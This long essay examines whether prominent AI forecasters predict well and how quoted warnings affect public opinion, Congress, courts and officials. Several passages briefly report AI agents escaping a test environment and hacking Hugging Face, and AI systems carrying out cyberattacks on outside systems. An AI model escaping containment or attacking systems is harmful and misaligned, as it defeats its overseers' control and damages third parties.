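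That result may not apply to other subjects. When thousands of followers buy a share on a tip, they push up its price, which may later fall back, so popularity can make a tip bad. With AI, prominence could instead make a forecast more accurate, because a famous executive's optimistic forecast can attract the money that helps it come true.

Accuracy sometimes brings fame. The statistician Nate Silver became a celebrity for forecasting American elections well. *Was Nate Silver the most accurate 2012 election pundit?*, from the Center for Applied Rationality, compared his probabilities for the presidential race in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., with other people's. Silver's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.009. The much less famous Drew Linzer got 0.004, and Wang and Ferguson got 0.008. These gaps are small, and the state results in one election aren't independent, but the comparison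 shows that a famous forecaster can be excellent without being the best.

Fame from a single bold success is a much less reliable sign of accuracy. Denrell and Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. In a hypothetical group of 100 forecasters, 20 predict an upheaval every year, whatever the evidence. The other 80 weigh the evidence, and only eight of them predict this year's upheaval. When it arrives, 28 people can say they predicted it, but 20 of them would have predicted one in any year.

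Denrell and Fang found this pattern in the *Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of economists. Sung Won Sohn, one of the economists surveyed, correctly predicted high inflation when most of his colleagues expected it to be low. He credited a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

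### Does the finding carry over to AI?

Todd's ranking looks like the reverse of Tetlock's. Over 18 months, it puts company leaders, who are among the most quoted people in the field, ahead of AI experts, with superforecasters and the general public last. If the ranking holds up, famous people have predicted more accurately than people with excellent scored forecasting records.

The first of several reasons for doubt is that Todd ranks people by occupation, and famous people come from many occupations. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun and Ed Zitron are also quoted a great deal, and their worst errors were in the opposite direction from Musk's. Taken together, prominent people seem to have erred in both directions, with the boomsters closer to the truth on AI's abilities. That is roughly what one would expect if the press favours people with one big idea and one of those ideas happened to be right.

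The groups also answered different questions. Panel members had to forecast whatever the organisers asked, while a chief executive picks the subject, often a product that the company is already building. The same forecasters can look sceptical or enthusiastic about AI depending on the subject. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, people underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and of research output, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy.

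Leaders are also marked leniently, since Todd's rule allows 18 months for a six-month claim. That doesn't explain all of their lead, though, because some of the panel members' errors were larger. In August 2025 Todd himself forecast that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and it scored 94% by September 2026. He expected a wait of at least four years and it took about 13 months, so his forecast was too slow by a factor of about four. A leader whose six-month prediction took 18 months was off by a factor of three, though Musk has been off by more.

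The biggest problem with the evidence is the period it covers. Tetlock's questions were mostly about politics and economics, where dramatic outcomes are rare, so cautious forecasters were usually right. In AI, dramatic outcomes kept happening between early 2025 and late 2026. Denrell and Fang's point applies here, because some of the people who predicted those outcomes would have predicted them in any year, as the founders of the field did in the 1960s. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs make more of the spectacular hits but have worse batting averages. Eighteen months in which most of the results depended on one fast trend is too short to measure a forecaster's average accuracy.

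Even so, one of Tetlock's findings has clearly not carried over to AI. Gardner and Tetlock write that in politics, knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*, but specialists have repeatedly forecast AI more accurately than superforecasters have.

Simple extrapolation beat most of the political experts, and extending the faster trend that began in 2024 would also have beaten most AI forecasters. It would have beaten Todd's early forecasts even though he was cautious and knew the subject.

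Finally, Todd has a stake in the result. A finding that company leaders were nearly right helps clear both them and him of the charge of hype, and his newsletter about AGI has more to offer readers if AGI is near. He is open about his mistakes. He counts three of his formal forecasts as within his stated range and two as much too slow, and he says that his forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. But he chose which forecasts to compare, and his headline claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong. The volunteers whose forecasts Epoch AI analysed were almost exactly right on two of five tests and too high on a third. Few of them were famous, which suggests that following the field closely matters more than being well known in it.

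### What a fair test would need

The comparison of election forecasters is a good model because everyone in it gave a probability for each of the same 51 contests, all decided on a single day. A version for AI would ask people the press often quotes and people it doesn't the same questions on the same day, and each person would give a probability for each of several deadlines. The questions should be the same because some are much easier than others. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, notes that it is easier to say whether Scotland will declare independence this month than whether Vladimir Putin will be Russia's president at the end of 2030.

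Stated probabilities would also remove two excuses. Tetlock and colleagues point out that "might happen" can mean anything from a 10% to a 90% chance, and that forecasters whose predictions haven't come true tend to say that the event nearly happened or will happen eventually. Musk's supporters and Zitron's both say that the predicted events will happen eventually.

The researchers would have to measure prominence before the outcomes are known, for instance by counting each person's quotations in a fixed set of newspapers over the previous year. Otherwise the test would include people who became famous because they were right. The questions should cover subjects that change slowly, such as employment and hospital practice, as well as test scores. Each person would also have to answer many questions, since it takes between 150 and 200 predictions to distinguish someone who is right 60% of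 the time from someone flipping a coin.

It would be hard to get famous people to take part. Tetlock's experts wanted anonymity, and Musk has ignored every bet that Marcus has offered him. Scoring only volunteers would make famous people look more accurate than they are, because those most willing to give probabilities are probably the most careful. Instead, whenever a prominent person makes a dated prediction in the news, researchers could put the same question to a panel of unquoted specialists that week. Several readers who don't know who made the prediction could then judge what probability it implies.

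The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP, already meets several of these conditions, because all its members answer the same dated questions. But it reports results for experts as one group, without separating those the press often quotes from those it rarely or never does. Its organisers could get a first answer with little extra work by counting how often the press has quoted each expert and comparing that with the expert's scores. Until somebody does this, the claim that famous people forecast AI worse than others rests on evidence from politics and share tips, while the opposite claim rests on an 18-month period when optimistic forecasts did well.

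## What quoted predictions do to public and policy beliefs about AI risk

The errors of famous forecasters matter much more if their forecasts change people's minds. Barakat and Huang both assume that coverage does this, but opinion polls can't confirm it, because worried people may seek out worrying news. A better test is to show a prediction to a randomly chosen group and compare their beliefs with those of people who didn't see it. Such experiments are fairly rare. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI and found that 12.4% of them, or about 31, used survey experiments. Hardly any of the empirical studies dealt with AGI.

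### News of a possible catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in the first half of 2024. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same across groups, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times.

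In the first experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated AI as more capable of causing one than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. The effect was nearly the same in the third experiment, at 0.25 points. On a ten-point scale, the effect was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

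Some of this may be general alarm. In the first experiment, the catastrophe items also raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points. Because the control group read nothing, the experiments can't fully separate the effect of a warning from the effect of reading five items about AI.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as Dandurand and colleagues said the 2023 open letter did. They found one sign of this in their second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The drop did not appear in the larger third experiment, where people considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophes regardless of what they had read.

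This is good evidence against the idea that readers have a fixed supply of worry. It doesn't fully answer Dandurand and colleagues, though, because newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. An article about extinction could displace one about exploited workers even if every reader cared about both.

A longer, face-to-face appeal seems to have had a bigger effect, but the evidence is weaker. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised questions and counterarguments for 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the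 answers 89 people gave before and after the event.

The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, if nobody intervenes, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, although only 35 people changed their answer, 29 of them upward. The average rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

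The study had no control group, one of its two researchers was the speaker, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard for an hour. The audience was also unusual, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The pattern among newcomers is still plausible, because people who know little about a subject have less reason to stick to their first answer.

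### Dates and percentages

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether the date experts predict for advanced AI affects public opinion. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to a control group or to read one of three texts, in which experts predicted that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to the UC Merced abstract of *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), earlier dates generally didn't make people more worried about losing jobs, nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, retraining or limits on automation. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups, reading any of the predictions increased concern about unemployment but didn't change policy preferences much.

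UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that 2060 was the only predicted date that significantly raised worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the distant date more credible, though they didn't measure credibility. If they are right, an early date can weaken a warning. The people who weren't worried by the 2026 date also had a point, since American unemployment is still low as that year ends.

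Quoted figures also have a small effect on beliefs. In *Expecting job replacement by GenAI*, Aoki, Park and colleagues (2025) surveyed full-time workers in the United States and Japan in May and June 2024. They told some workers that "a well-known study" estimated that AI could replace 14% of current jobs, and told others 47%. The workers gave their own estimates of job replacement one, five and ten years ahead, before and after reading the figure.

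The Americans moved their ten-year estimates of the share of jobs AI will replace about 7% of the way towards the figure they saw, and the Japanese moved theirs about 11%. As a result, Americans who read 47% gave estimates only about 2.3 percentage points higher than those who read 14%. In Japan the gap was about 3.6 points. Almost half of the Americans and 59% of the Japanese didn't change their ten-year estimate at all. People moved their one-year estimates only 2% or 3% of the way.

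The original studies estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, but Aoki and colleagues used the stronger word "replaced" because they thought "exposed" was ambiguous. Headline writers make similar changes, so the experiment was realistic in that respect. However, the workers saw no named source or date, and a name they trusted might have influenced them more.

The same prediction also affected workers differently in the two countries. Japanese workers who came to expect more job replacement became more willing to use AI at work. The Americans did not become more willing, but they expected weaker demand for their own jobs in the short term. A newspaper that prints "AI could replace 47% of jobs" may therefore push some readers to learn the technology and make others pessimistic about their job prospects.

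### Trust in the messenger

Sanchis asked 6,300 people in 19 countries whom they trust when forming an opinion about AI. Academics came first, and almost half of respondents trusted journalists. Chief executives ranked lower, among the least trusted groups according to her summary, even though they were the largest group of commentators in her media sample.

The public may view academics who work on AI less favorably than academics in general. In a national probability survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, American adults saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists as a whole, mainly because of doubts about AI scientists' prudence. This doesn't contradict Sanchis, who asked people to compare academics with executives and regulators, not with other academics.

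People's stated trust may not predict which messages change their minds. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, 2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short text saying that AI either helps or harms the environment, credited to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how far each text moved the average rating from the control group's.

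| What the text said about AI and the environment | Credited to a scientist | Credited to a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The messenger made little difference. Among the many other outcomes the researchers measured, it affected only people's interest in AI-enabled fridges. The content mattered more. The negative texts moved beliefs by about 15% of the scale, twice the effect that Hoes and Gilardi found for catastrophe headlines on their scale. Most people had probably never thought much about AI's electricity use. Participants who read any of the texts rated themselves as less informed about the subject than the control group did.

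Beliefs again moved more than policy preferences. The negative texts shifted support for regulating AI companies by about 5 points on the 200-point scale, compared with 29 points for beliefs about the environment. But both messengers, a scientist and a journalist reporting scientists' findings, were fairly neutral, so the experiment can't show how people respond to a chief executive with shares in the company.

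*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, reports how groups of conservative and liberal Americans reacted as they listened to messages about AI risk in July and August 2026. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

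Warnings about a product should be more persuasive when they come from people who profit from it, but some listeners evidently doubt that such warnings go against the speakers' interests. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), former technology executive Steve Dowling describes these remarks as partly fundraising and partly ego, although an adviser to chief executives says some chief executives are sincerely concerned. A conservative who agrees with Dowling has no reason to be persuaded by Altman's worry.

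For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident from July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of this and many were horrified. The researchers report a "sizable persuasive effect" and say participants stopped dismissing future dangers as fearmongering.

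This was not a randomised experiment. The August groups were different people, and Engagious changed other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. But the result is plausible, and it supports Bengio's decision to base his UN speech on events. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports that Neri and Cozman argued in 2019 that experts' public statements, more than actual incidents, had made people aware of existential risk. The result also makes that claim outdated, since there were incidents to point to by the summer of 2026.

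Agreement among experts may sway the public more than any one expert's fame. In two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people that scientists agreed raised their support for AI. Consensus messages can't be used for the date of AGI, because experts' estimates differ by decades.

An experiment that gave everyone the same warning about AI risk and varied only the speaker would show more clearly how the speaker affects beliefs. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) contains data from one such experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about an AI risk, credited to scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, science influencers or an AI. With only about 106 people per source, the sample is too small to detect differences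 as small as those between the scientist and the journalist in the environmental experiment.

### What the public believes

The public's views on AI differ from those of experts, so people do not simply absorb what prominent experts say. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, reports expectations that match neither those of people who predict catastrophe nor those of optimists. Respondents who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to think uncontrollable superintelligence was further away, but the link was weak and only a quarter of those invited took part.

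The positive share of the coverage that Sanchis analysed fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in the first half of 2026, while the share of people who said they trusted AI rose from 26% to 30%. She thinks everyday use is now shaping opinion more than headlines are. Measurements from two periods can't prove this, but they are also evidence against the idea that public trust simply follows the tone of the news.

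How worried the public seems depends heavily on the question. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, according to a YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite. When pollsters asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem, without suggesting answers, well under 1% named computers or technology. Both results can be true because it is easy to agree that preventing extinction is important, and people can believe it while thinking far more often about prices or immigration.

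Campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. In their test on 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and messages about existential risk had the least. Predictions about jobs therefore seem more likely to have political consequences than predictions about extinction, even though the extinction warning had already reached heads of government.

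### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gives no date or probability, so nobody can score it for accuracy.

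Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk word for word in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public weighs such risks, notes that the White House and Downing Street had also discussed the risk before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. The countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. Britain also set up a public institute to test those models.

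Von der Leyen's speech shows that a quoted warning published on a website reached the president of the European Commission in under four months. It is much weaker evidence that the warning caused any policy. The Commission had proposed the European Union's AI Act two years earlier, in April 2021. The American hearing at which Altman said that AI could "go quite wrong" was on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the statement. By then ChatGPT had been out for nearly six months, and the open letter calling for a halt had been in the news since March. Politicians would probably have held hearings that year without the statement, though they might have talked less about extinction.

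Surveys of officials have the same difficulty. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Too much happened between the two rounds to attribute a change in the officials' views to one quoted warning.

Some of the people who signed the statement later advised lawmakers. In July 2023 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how to regulate AI, and all three witnesses, Amodei, Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed. Two were academics, so the panel was less dominated by industry than CARMA's sample of news coverage, but none of the three thought the extinction risk overblown. One hearing can't show who usually testifies. A count of witnesses across all AI hearings, sorted by employer and by whether they had signed the statement, would show whether legislators hear from a wider range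 of people than newspaper readers do.

Some critics thought the statement had too much influence. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and urged people to discuss actual risks instead. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that these narratives don't distract the public from other risks, but a summit has limited time, so attention to one danger there can come at another's expense.

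### Amodei's unemployment figure

Amodei's May 2025 forecast of 10% to 20% unemployment within one to five years soon reached the Senate. That November, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor. When he announced the bill, Hawley said experts projected that AI could drive unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next five years.

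The range and end date match Amodei's, but Hawley presents one chief executive's suggestion as what "experts" project. A listener would assume that several people had independently reached the same figure. Hawley kept the word "could", which some newspapers dropped when they reported Amodei's forecast about code.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Even in a scenario where AI progresses rapidly, the economists' forecasts were nowhere near Amodei's numbers, according to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. In that scenario, experts expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the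 fall, or about 10 million jobs.

That is a large loss, but it would take 25 years rather than five. It is also a different measure, since people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. A senator could have cited the economists to support the same bill, though the bill would have sounded less urgent.

It is hard to say how much Amodei's forecast contributed. Hawley had been questioning AI companies since the 2023 hearings, so the forecast probably gave him a quotable figure for a view he already held. The bill is a sensible response to an uncertain forecast because the data it requests from companies would help show whether the forecast is coming true.

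In the experiments, quoted numbers changed ordinary readers' beliefs only a little, but they may matter more in Congress. A legislator can use a number without strongly believing it, as long as it is quotable and comes from someone whose job makes it sound authoritative.

### Executives' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco asking a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the complaint relies partly on documented cyberattacks by AI systems and partly on the companies' own statements that their technology could someday destroy humanity. The groups argue that no other industry may treat making unsafe products, "much less ones that could kill us all", as inevitable.

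The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including developing AGI or superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. No court has ruled on these claims, and the companies had not yet responded when Bot Mutiny published the article the next day.

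Quotations serve a different purpose in court than in a newspaper. Courts generally let one side use the other side's own words as evidence, so a chief executive's warning can help show that a company knew of a danger and carried on. The warning is much weaker evidence of how big the danger is. An executive's estimate of extinction risk is as much a guess as Hinton's, and the judge may well ask for better evidence than several famous people's guesses.

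The companies could borrow the "corporate puffery" defence that Tesla used against investors who sued over Musk's promises about driverless cars. They might say that "AI could end badly" is too vague to prove that a product is dangerous, just as an optimistic forecast can be too vague to mislead an investor. One weakness of this argument is that the investors had to show that Musk misled them, whereas these groups are trying to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful. Another is that the recent cyberattacks are specific events.

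Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), the press release from one of the groups, has a headline that mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks but not extinction. That fits the message tests' findings on which dangers people take seriously.

The suit could also make executives more guarded. Coxon says many already choose their words carefully in public. If warnings become evidence against the company, its lawyers will have good reason to recommend even more care. The public would then hear less from the people who know the most about unreleased systems, and what it did hear would sound more reassuring.

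### Officials who dismissed the warnings

Quoted warnings have also failed to persuade some powerful people. President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. By November, Swenson reports, he had said he was open to more guardrails, although he had so far encouraged the companies to police themselves. The scientists' warnings may not have caused his change of tone, which coincided with an election campaign and more news of AI agents attacking outside systems.

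People sometimes reject a warning because a predicted date seems to have passed. Examples include Huang's claim that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong and Bolt's use of the radiology prediction. David Sacks, then Trump's White House adviser on AI, reasoned the same way in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. He wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that they had predicted a rapid take-off, in which the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but that the leading models were close together.

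Sacks had a point about the state of the market that summer. But AI 2027, the best-known scenario of this kind, put its take-off in 2027, so he judged it almost two years early. Its writers later estimated that events were running only months behind the scenario. A delay that short gives a government little reason to relax, and it has no bearing on whether people could control such a system once it arrived.

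Early dates still hurt the people who give them. Each time Musk's deadline for superhuman AI passes, people who want to dismiss the subject get a new example, which they can also use against scientists who never endorsed his date. None of these experiments measured that harm. Participants read one prediction once and answered questions straight afterwards, whereas newspaper readers have for years watched the same people miss one deadline and announce another.
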